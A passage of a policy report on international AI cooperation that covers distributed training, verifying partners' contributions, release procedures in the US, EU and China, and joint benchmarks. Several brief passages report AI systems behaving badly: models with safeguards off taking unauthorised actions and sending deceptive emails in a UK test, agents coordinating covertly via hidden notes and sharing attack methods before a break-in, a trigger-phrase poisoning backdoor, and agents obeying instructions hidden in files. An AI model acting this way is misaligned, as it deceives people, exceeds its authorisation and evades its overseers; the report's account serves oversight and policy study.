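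Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) later trained larger models, of up to 10 billion weights, with an exchange every 30 steps, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. At 10 billion weights, the loss (the average prediction error) was 2.090 for ordinary training, 2.086 for DiLoCo with two copies of the model and 2.096 with four. By their formula for ordinary training, the loss with four copies is about what an ordinary run would reach with 6% less compute.

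Training more copies of the model in parallel raises the loss, but the increase shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. A project with three or four national sites should waste much less compute if the pattern holds for frontier models, but nobody has published a test at that size.

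In April 2026, Google described a version in which sites don't wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. All of the sites belonged to one company. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

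The largest public run among strangers came a month earlier. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. They sent only the largest changes to the weights, in a coarse numerical form, which made each message 146 times smaller.

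Covenant-72B did slightly better than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, on some benchmarks and slightly worse on others, after training on about half as much text. Its training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips, more than slow connections, will keep such volunteer projects behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. Governments with large data centres would not have that shortage. The EU's planned gigafactories, for example, could use DiLoCo to train one model together if their investors agreed.

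### Who has the weights afterwards

Every DiLoCo site receives the complete weights at the start of each round. If the United States and China trained a model this way, each would end up with a working copy of the final model and several earlier versions. Neither could stop the other from adapting it for military use. The parties would avoid the cost and disputes of building a shared site, but they would give up joint custody of the model. The method suits allies, or rivals who intend to publish the weights anyway.

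Easier long-distance training also makes it harder to enforce any agreement that limits training runs outside the joint project. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large central sites are easy to detect, and that new methods could let developers spread a run over several sites with slower connections. Engineers who developed these methods for a joint project would also know how to use them to hide a private run.

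Another approach is to divide the model itself. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, so one site can hold the early layers and another the later ones. Neither site could run the model alone. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed that contributors to such a model should receive rights to use it in proportion to the compute they supplied.

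In May and June 2026, Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research trained a model of 8.6 billion weights, which they split into seven stages. Outsiders could join with consumer graphics cards, each of which held one stage. The cards had to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the team compressed that traffic about a hundredfold. The run lasted 40 days and processed 63% as much text per unit of chip capacity as an ordinary data centre would.

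No outsider needed to hold the whole model, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and stored the backup copies, so it could probably have assembled the complete model. A project between rivals would need to divide the stages and the backups among different parties.

A thief might also collect the model's pieces one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to make pieces taken at different times incompatible, and reports that rebuilding the model from them would cost about as much as training it from scratch. That would remove most of the reason to steal it, but nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model or against a government's best engineers.

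| | One guarded site | DiLoCo | Model divided between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the complete weights** | The site, under a split key | Every site | Nobody, if different parties hold the stages |
| **What crosses borders during training** | Very little | Net changes, every hour or so | Intermediate results, all the time |
| **What one party can do alone** | The host can seize or close the site | Copy the model and leave | Stop the model from running |
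| **Scale so far** | Frontier models, each under one company | 72 billion weights | 8.6 billion weights |

### Checking that each party does its share

Parties can count the chips at a common site, but in a distributed run they have to judge a distant partner by what it sends. Google's newer version of DiLoCo gives more influence to sites that process more text, but it relies on each site to report its own figures. Under its formula, a site that doubled its claimed token count for the same number of steps would quadruple its influence. Google has no reason to misreport the figures from its own data centres, but a rival taking part in a joint run might have one.

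Lidin and colleagues used an automatic checking system called Gauntlet. It applies a site's change to the model and measures whether the model then predicts a small sample of text better. It also compares the gain on text the site was supposed to use with the gain on other text. A site whose change helps more on the other text gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work. The system also scales down unusually large changes so that no site can dominate the average. On average, 24 sites submitted work each round, and the system used work from 17.

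Such a test shows that a contribution is useful, but not how many chips produced it. To check that, the parties could repeat some of the work. Each site would save its weights at regular intervals, and an inspector would rerun randomly chosen steps on trusted chips. If a site had faked 10% of its steps, checking 20 random steps would have an 88% chance of exposing it. At ten seconds a step, the check would use very little computing time. However, the inspector would need similar chips and would see both the weights and the data.

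Data is harder to check. Before the run, each party could publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset, so that it could later prove it had not swapped the files. Inspectors could read a random sample, but the sample would almost certainly miss a few harmful documents among billions. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 such documents could make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The number needed hardly rose with the size of the model. Gauntlet would not catch this, because a model with a hidden trigger can still predict ordinary text well. Rivals would probably accept only data that all of them could search in full, and would test the finished model separately.

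### When a party leaves during the run

DiLoCo still works well when some sites are missing. In one of the 2023 tests, Douillard and colleagues cut the number of sites from eight to four halfway through training. The model was about as good as one trained on four sites and then eight, so the total amount of computation mattered more than its timing. In another test, each site's message failed to arrive half the time, which raised perplexity by only 2.1%.

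*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, in which a central program combines whatever changes have arrived and gives an absent site a weight of zero. A site that comes back copies the current model from another site and resumes training. If one of four equal sites left for good halfway through a run, the other three would need a third more time to finish the second half.

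The political damage would be greater, because the departing party would take the latest weights and could finish the training at home. Leaving is most tempting when the model is nearly complete and the partners have paid for most of it. A contract could require a deposit that a party loses if it leaves early, but a few hundred million dollars would not stop a government that wanted the model for its army. The central program raises a similar concern, because whoever runs it holds the weights and decides whose contributions to use. In the Covenant run, each site downloaded the chosen contributions and updated its own copy of the model. Rivals could do the same and compare their results.

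At a single site, a member that leaves loses access, and the rest keep training with its chips if the treaty allows. They should also replace the key and destroy the old shares, because otherwise the former member would still hold a valid share. The dangerous case is when the host leaves. The remaining members could then restart elsewhere from encrypted backups in other countries, if enough of them still held shares and they could find several hundred thousand chips.

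If parties each held different layers of a model, one that left would take its layers with it, and the rest would be of little use without them. Pluralis guarded against this by keeping about 15 copies of each middle stage, or group of layers, on different machines. Its outside contributors left 607 times and joined 669 times, yet the run slowed markedly only twice, once because a single stage had lost many machines. States could store an encrypted copy of every stage with a neutral party and unlock it only if one of them left.

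### Sharing less than a whole model

Rivals that find all three layouts too risky could instead share some of the inputs to a model. Joint datasets would reveal the least, as long as each party chose what to contribute. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it. The United States and China could do this for mathematics problems with checkable answers, or for public text in languages that neither serves well. Each side would learn which subjects the other thinks are worth paying for and how it filters text, but not how it trains its models.

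Some data, such as medical records, cannot leave its owner. Abecassis and colleagues point to a collaboration between GENCI, the French national computing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, a design close to DiLoCo's. A skilled partner can still sometimes recover fragments of the data from those changes.

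The parties could also train a base model together and then adapt it separately, as Abecassis and colleagues propose for mid-sized economies. Each party would see everything about the base model, including its weights, but nothing about the others' later training. That later training leaves much room for competition, as Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 showed. But sharing the base model would save little, because strong open-weight base models are already free. A joint base model makes most sense for a group that wants to influence what goes into it.

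Sharing failed experiments could save much more than sharing a base model, but it would also reveal more about where each laboratory expects progress. A rival can often guess a laboratory's next idea from its last few failures. The parties could delay publication by six months, but competitors a few months apart would have repeated many of the experiments by then.

Another risk is that a laboratory could falsely report that a promising method failed, to steer others away from it. Honest reports of failure can also mislead, because the failure may come from a programming mistake or from testing the idea on too small a model. Reports would therefore need to include the code and settings, so that others could rerun a few of the experiments at low cost.

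Two laboratories could reveal less by checking only for overlaps between their planned experiments. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets each side submit a list and learn which entries appear on both, without seeing the rest. If both planned the same experiment, one could run it and share the result. They would first have to agree on a standard way to describe experiments, and each would have to trust the other not to fill its list with guesses about its rival's plans.

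## Agreeing on common procedures for releasing models

Rivals can agree on how to release models without sharing the weights, data or experiments behind them. A release procedure mostly sets out dates, tests and responsibilities, and the United States, the EU and China have each begun to define these. Their procedures differ in which models they cover and how much a government can enforce, and the American text is secret.

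### From thresholds to withdrawal

A full procedure has eight steps:

1. The developer sets risk thresholds. One might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. For each threshold, the developer decides in advance which safeguards it would need.
2. Its staff test the model against the thresholds, with the safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do at its most dangerous.
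3. Outside testers repeat the most important tests and add their own.
4. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters on requests and better protection for the weights, and checks that they hold up under attack.
5. Vetted customers get access first, and others follow if nothing goes wrong.
6. The developer monitors how people use the model.
7. It reports serious incidents to an authority by a fixed deadline.
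8. It restricts or withdraws the model if its reasons for thinking the model safe no longer hold.

The thresholds have to be set first, because a company that has already seen a model's scores will be tempted to set them just above those scores. The second and third steps also need safety rules. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested two American models that had internet access, with key safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

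The last step works only for closed models. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Open-weight models therefore need stricter tests before release.

### Models that only staff use

Most rules take effect when a company releases a model to outsiders, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to agents working on security tests of an unreleased model. According to Nolan, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository in May, and later shared partial attack methods and divided up the work.

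Internal use also matters to rivals, because a developer can use one model to help build the next and widen its lead without outsiders knowing. If tests are required only before release, a company can delay them for as long as it uses the model only internally.

Existing rules cover internal use of AI poorly. China's apply only to services for the public and explicitly exclude organisations that use AI internally. The EU expects light tests throughout development but a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. METR (2025) also published a safety framework document with a section for internal-use risk reports. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI wants governments to have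 more visibility into internal deployments and to require incident reports.

A common procedure could close the gap by requiring the first two steps before staff use a model for real work or connect it to the internet. The developer would repeat both steps before releasing the model externally and after any major further training.

### What the three powers require now

| | United States: voluntary framework | EU: AI Act and code of practice | China: binding filing rules, plus a national framework of advice |
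|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | A classified benchmark of hacking ability | Each company sets measurable tiers for each risk | Pass marks for avoiding forbidden content; the framework advises grading by capability and use |
| **Tests before release** | Government access for up to 30 days | The company tests, then reports to the AI Office | The company runs a set content test, then files the results |
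| **Outside testers** | Government officials | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Regulators may test the service themselves |
| **Safeguards** | None published | Must withstand attempts to defeat them | Filters, refusals and labels |
| **Staged access** | "Trusted partners" first | Suggested as one option | No rule |
| **Monitoring** | None published | Required, with access for outside evaluators | The provider must stop and report illegal content |
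| **Incident reports** | No known federal deadline | Within 2 to 15 days | Within four hours for larger cybersecurity incidents |
| **Withdrawal** | Export controls, used in June 2026 | The Commission can require it | Regulators can suspend a service |

The American procedure began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to the first trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

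Officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies in August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the review, the company's staff have limited access to the model, and detailed logs record who uses it. This is the only American provision that directly addresses internal use. But officials asked for models nearly ready to launch, so staff may have used a model for months before the restriction begins.

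Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. The administration has since declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy is a serious obstacle to a common procedure because other governments cannot align their rules with a text they haven't read.

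The framework is less voluntary in practice than on paper. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence requirement. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and both episodes came before the framework was finished. Still, after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for almost three weeks, other companies will find it hard to refuse a review.

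The EU's rules are public and have legal force. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, and most show how they do this by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Under its safety chapter, a company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

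Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025. The law also binds companies that did not sign. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and require a recall. The office regards talks with companies as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so it may not use these powers for some time.

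China has the oldest binding procedure of the three. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any public chatbot able to influence opinion and file it with the regulator, which had accepted more than 600 services by late 2025. Under a national standard, the company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 31 risks include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but few concern weapons or loss of control.

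Chinese advice on dangerous capabilities is closer to Western practice. Version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed framework in July 2025. Like the national framework, it does not bind companies. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against these lines and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one.

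### Where the rules agree and where they clash

The powers agree most on which dangers are worst. The Shanghai framework, the EU's code and the policies of the leading American companies all list cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. The EU and China both require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Staged access is common in Europe and America. The EU suggests it in its code, and American officials have already asked for it.

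Chinese and American rules about political content conflict. Chinese regulators expect a model to refuse or redirect questions that challenge the Communist Party. When the American agency CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it counted their repetition of misleading Party narratives as a flaw. Training that helps a model pass the Chinese test can therefore make it fail the American one. A common procedure would have to let each country set its own rules on such content.

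The clash over open weights is harder to set aside, because it affects the dangers that all three care about. The EU applies its duties to open-weight models that are powerful enough. The American framework excludes open models, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. China's filing rules apply to services, so a company that only published weights would largely escape them. American companies would object to a joint procedure that covered only closed models, because it would apply to most of the leading American models but few of the best Chinese ones.

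Secrecy causes a third conflict. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires unredacted reports, except where national security law requires redactions. If American officials classified the results of a hacking test, the AI Office could receive a report without its most important findings. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the American framework also bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even the United States' allies would have to rely on American judgement of the models.

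### What companies have done without a treaty

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish their thresholds and safeguards by the Paris summit in February 2025. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, all of them signatories. None of the twelve was Chinese, though three Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These include testing models by attacking them, but are vaguer than the Seoul commitments about when companies should stop.

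Some signatories kept their promises late or changed them. xAI published a draft policy in time for the Paris summit but finished it only in August 2025. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report on it about three weeks later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

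Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under their 2025 agreement, members tell one another about flaws in safeguards, attempts to misuse or steal models, and new dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a phrase that defeats its safeguards, the others can check their own models the same day. No Chinese company is a member. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to detect Chinese attempts to distil their models, so Chinese companies are unlikely to share their own weaknesses there.

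In autumn 2026 two American companies gave outside assessors much more access. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Because METR works inside both companies, it can compare how two rivals apply the same step. No government has publicly made such a comparison. The companies still choose their assessors and set the terms, and either could end its arrangement.

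Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the missing skills back in. Still, a Chinese company gave up some performance for safety without a treaty or a known government order.

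### Accepting another country's test results

Mutual recognition is an agreement between parties to accept each other's test results. Governments have used it, or something close to it, for products that can kill people. Three such precedents involve different amounts of trust.

Chemical companies once had to repeat the same toxicity tests for each country where they sold a product. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed to accept one another's data if the laboratory used the OECD's test methods and followed its rules of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry a net €309 million a year. Members still make their own decisions, so one can ban a chemical that another allows. India,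 Brazil and South Africa, which are not OECD members, also take part fully, but China does not.

China's drug regulator did join the equivalent body for medicines, now called the International Council for Harmonisation, in 2017. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States had founded it in 1990. The council's best-known product is a common application file with five parts. The first differs from region to region, while the other four hold the summaries and the evidence on quality, animal tests and human trials. A regulator can still ask for a small local study if it suspects a drug works differently in its population. China began to accept foreign trial data more widely in 2018, after years of requiring local trials for most imported drugs.

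A release file for AI models could have the same structure. The common parts would describe the model, the test setup, the results and the safeguards, and the regional part would cover local law and language. Drug companies had a strong reason to want this structure because they sell the same pill everywhere. American AI companies mostly stay out of China, so they would gain less from it.

The nuclear industry's arrangement involves rivals most directly. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow in 1989. Teams of engineers from other countries visit a plant for two or three weeks, watch the staff at work and report weaknesses to the operator. Eastern and Western plants have reviewed each other this way since the early 1990s. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be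 frank but prevents the public from checking whether a plant has fixed its faults.

Nuclear plant operators cooperate through the World Association of Nuclear Operators because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and because a plant in Hungary doesn't compete with one in Japan. AI companies share the first reason, but they compete for the same customers. Reviewers from a rival AI company would also learn far more that they could use at home than a visiting nuclear engineer does. Staff from METR, which doesn't build models, would be safer reviewers. The association's record is mixed. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member before the 2011 disaster, and afterwards the association made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning.

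### One model in three markets

Governments already repeat tests on the same model. Anthropic has agreed to let American officials test its models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed a separate agreement on June 1, 2026, for access to Mythos. The British institute tested Mythos 5 in July.

Suppose a company releases a closed model in the United States, the EU and China, and that thorough tests of hacking ability and weapons knowledge take eight tester-weeks each, while a test for loss of control takes six. American officials have concentrated on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, the EU requires all three tests, and China's filing requires none.

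| Tester-weeks | US | EU | China | With one shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Loss of control** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Local content rules and labels** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Rerunning a sample as a check** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 16 | 24 | 6 | 32 |

Running the tests separately takes 46 tester-weeks. A shared report on the two overlapping tests would save 14 of them, or 30%, all between the United States and the EU. If American officials insisted on running their classified hacking test anyway, the saving would fall to six tester-weeks. China would benefit only if it began to require tests for dangerous capabilities. If all three powers required all three tests, a shared report would cut the work from 74 tester-weeks to 34.

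Even 40 tester-weeks are worth little compared with a $2 billion training run. The larger gains would be in time and scarce skills. If the three powers each held a model for 30 days in turn, its release would be delayed by 90 days, about as long as the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed one in early December. With a shared report, all three could finish in the same month. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous biology, and they could examine other models instead of repeating each other's tests.

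The report would need a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested, since later training can change a model's abilities within weeks. It could include a public summary and a restricted part with the dangerous details. The EU's code would need little change to fit this scheme, because it already lets companies avoid duplicating assessments that remain appropriate and encourages them to share test methods. The scheme would be harder for the United States to adopt. In June the administration reportedly told its testing body, CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI did publish its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any halt was partial or brief.

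Testers would also need comparable access. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give American officials models with few or no safeguards. American companies are unlikely to give such models to a Chinese state laboratory. A neutral tester approved by both governments and working on the developer's premises might be acceptable, but the tester and the governments would still have to agree on what to test.

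### Weak rules and empty signatures

Critics of common rules expect them to be only as strict as the least willing member will accept, which is a reasonable fear in a negotiation where anyone can refuse. A government that wanted fast releases could also run lenient tests and rely on others to accept the results.

Aviation shows how a shared approval can spread a mistake, and how regulators who can still act alone can limit the damage. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the flawed American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator grounded the plane two days before the American one did, and European officials later examined it themselves and demanded further changes before they let it fly again.

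The chemical system avoids part of this problem by sharing data and leaving the decision to each government. A common procedure for AI could do the same, with a minimum set of tests that any power may exceed. Each government should also keep one test of its own. If a test has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw, a second, equally good independent test raises that to 96%, while sharing copies of the first report doesn't raise it at all. Rules can also be weak without an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises with competitors in mind, so a modest minimum standard that binds rivals could make it easier for the strictest companies to keep their own higher standards.

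A company's signature on a commitment is poor evidence that the company keeps it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used only public information to score 16 companies on the voluntary promises they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may do more than they disclose, since they have good reasons to keep quiet about security, but a rival government can't rely on protections it has seen no evidence of.

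Some steps are easier to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a company published its thresholds on time, and outside testers can probe a released model's safeguards. But checking whether staff used a model for months before testing it requires inside information, from access logs or people like METR's assessors. No Chinese company is publicly known to have admitted comparable outsiders, and American and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the word of each other's companies.

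The two governments could begin with the steps that require the least trust. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release and to set up a channel for incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging good practice would not commit either side to accept the other's results. They could then adopt a common report format, which would let each see what the other had left out. Later, they could accept each other's results on individual tests if reruns kept confirming them.

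## Building benchmarks that rival powers will accept

A government can check another's result by rerunning the test, but only if both run it the same way. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the three teams then read one another's code and logs. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted its final answer in different ways. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

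These teams were allies, met every week and used a model that anyone could download. If rivals had got the same scores while keeping their code secret, each could have suspected the other of bias. Rivals who want a joint benchmark therefore have to agree on much more than the questions.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The three institutes belong to a network founded in November 2024. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and afterwards confirmed a narrower focus on measurement and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South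 Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member and took no part in the joint tests.

After the 2024 pilot, the members moved from simple questions to harder tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) checked whether chatbots refuse harmful requests in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The Singaporean and Korean institutes later ran a smaller exercise on their own, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

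| Exercise | Participants | Models | Languages | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, 2024** | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Small differences in setup moved scores by 5 to 10 points |
| **Harmful requests, 2025** | Singapore and eight other members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to defeat safeguards | Safety in other languages was within about 10–15% of English |
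| **Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025** | The same nine members | Two unnamed models | Nine, including Mandarin | 156 tasks per language | The two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average |
| **Agents: hacking, 2025** | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests | Two unnamed open models | English | 119 hacking exercises | The choice of benchmark affected scores most |
| **Office data, 2026** | Singapore, South Korea | Three agents | Not the focus | 12 routine tasks, in two separately built environments | No agent did every task both correctly and safely |

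The United States helped run the pilot. It did not participate in 2025, although the testers used American code for some of the hacking exercises. In 2026 the members finished their first guidance for outside testers. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs. Rivals could adopt this guidance without joining the network.

### What to measure and who writes the tasks

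The gap between rivals can look small or large depending on which abilities a benchmark covers. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 97% on one mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 46% on a set of abstract puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and 44% on a test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The model appeared about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and eight months behind on those CAISI chose.

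A joint benchmark could take half its questions from each side and let each side strike out any of the other's questions it thought unfair. The organisers would publish the scores for the two halves separately. If Chinese models did relatively better on the Chinese half and American models on the American half, readers could see how much each side's choice of questions affected the scores.

The parties also need to measure a model's capability and safety separately. In the fraud and data-leak exercise, an agent failed a harmless task if it leaked a password, refused the task or could not work the tools, so an incapable agent could get the same score as a dangerous one. Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately. If an agent never sent an email, they did not give it credit for keeping secrets out of that email, and they recorded how often this happened.

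Some questions could come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that already has members on both sides. Its founding members in 2020 included Google and Nvidia as well as Alibaba and Baidu. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve areas, such as violent crime, hate and advice on weapons. A model gets one of five grades, from poor to excellent, mostly by comparison with a set of reference models. In May 2025 MLCommons and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation presented a trial Chinese version.

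Governments have already used AILuminate, which supplied 400 of the 699 English prompts in the 2025 exercise on harmful requests. But its prompts are mostly single requests to a chatbot, so they would not show whether an agent could break into a company's network.

### Languages

A benchmark that only works in English would give American developers an advantage and miss risks to Chinese users. But translating an English benchmark is not enough. Vij and colleagues found that translated prompts kept English names and foreign cultural references, which made them less useful as tests. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models they tested sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, so a scorer who read only the first sentence would have counted those answers as refusals.

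Testing agents across languages also requires translating software. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent has to use, the agent fails because of the translation. Seah and colleagues found that agents were less likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in Farsi files, apparently because they were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. The Canadian testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

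Political answers also vary by language. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. A joint benchmark should leave out political content because the two countries' rules on it conflict. For other subjects, native speakers should write some questions from scratch in each language and translate them into the other.

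### Public and secret questions

Anyone can inspect public questions for mistakes and bias, but developers can also train on them. Secret questions prevent this only while they stay secret, and a rival has little reason to trust questions it has never seen. MLCommons compromises in its AILuminate benchmark by publishing half of the 24,000 English prompts for practice and keeping the other half hidden.

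Two governments could each keep a secret set of test questions. Before testing begins, each would publish a digital fingerprint of its questions to rule out later swaps. After the test, each would reveal a random tenth of its questions for the other to check. Those questions would no longer be secret, so both sides would have to keep writing replacements.

The owner of a closed model sees all the questions that a tester sends to its servers and could save them for training. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a tester can run them on machines it owns or rents. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, so DeepSeek did not see CAISI's private questions.

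### The test setup

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when the testers used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize foundation results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard setup as 79%. Anthropic's model therefore leads by almost nine points when both use the standard setup, but OpenAI's would lead by 21 if it alone used an adapted setup.

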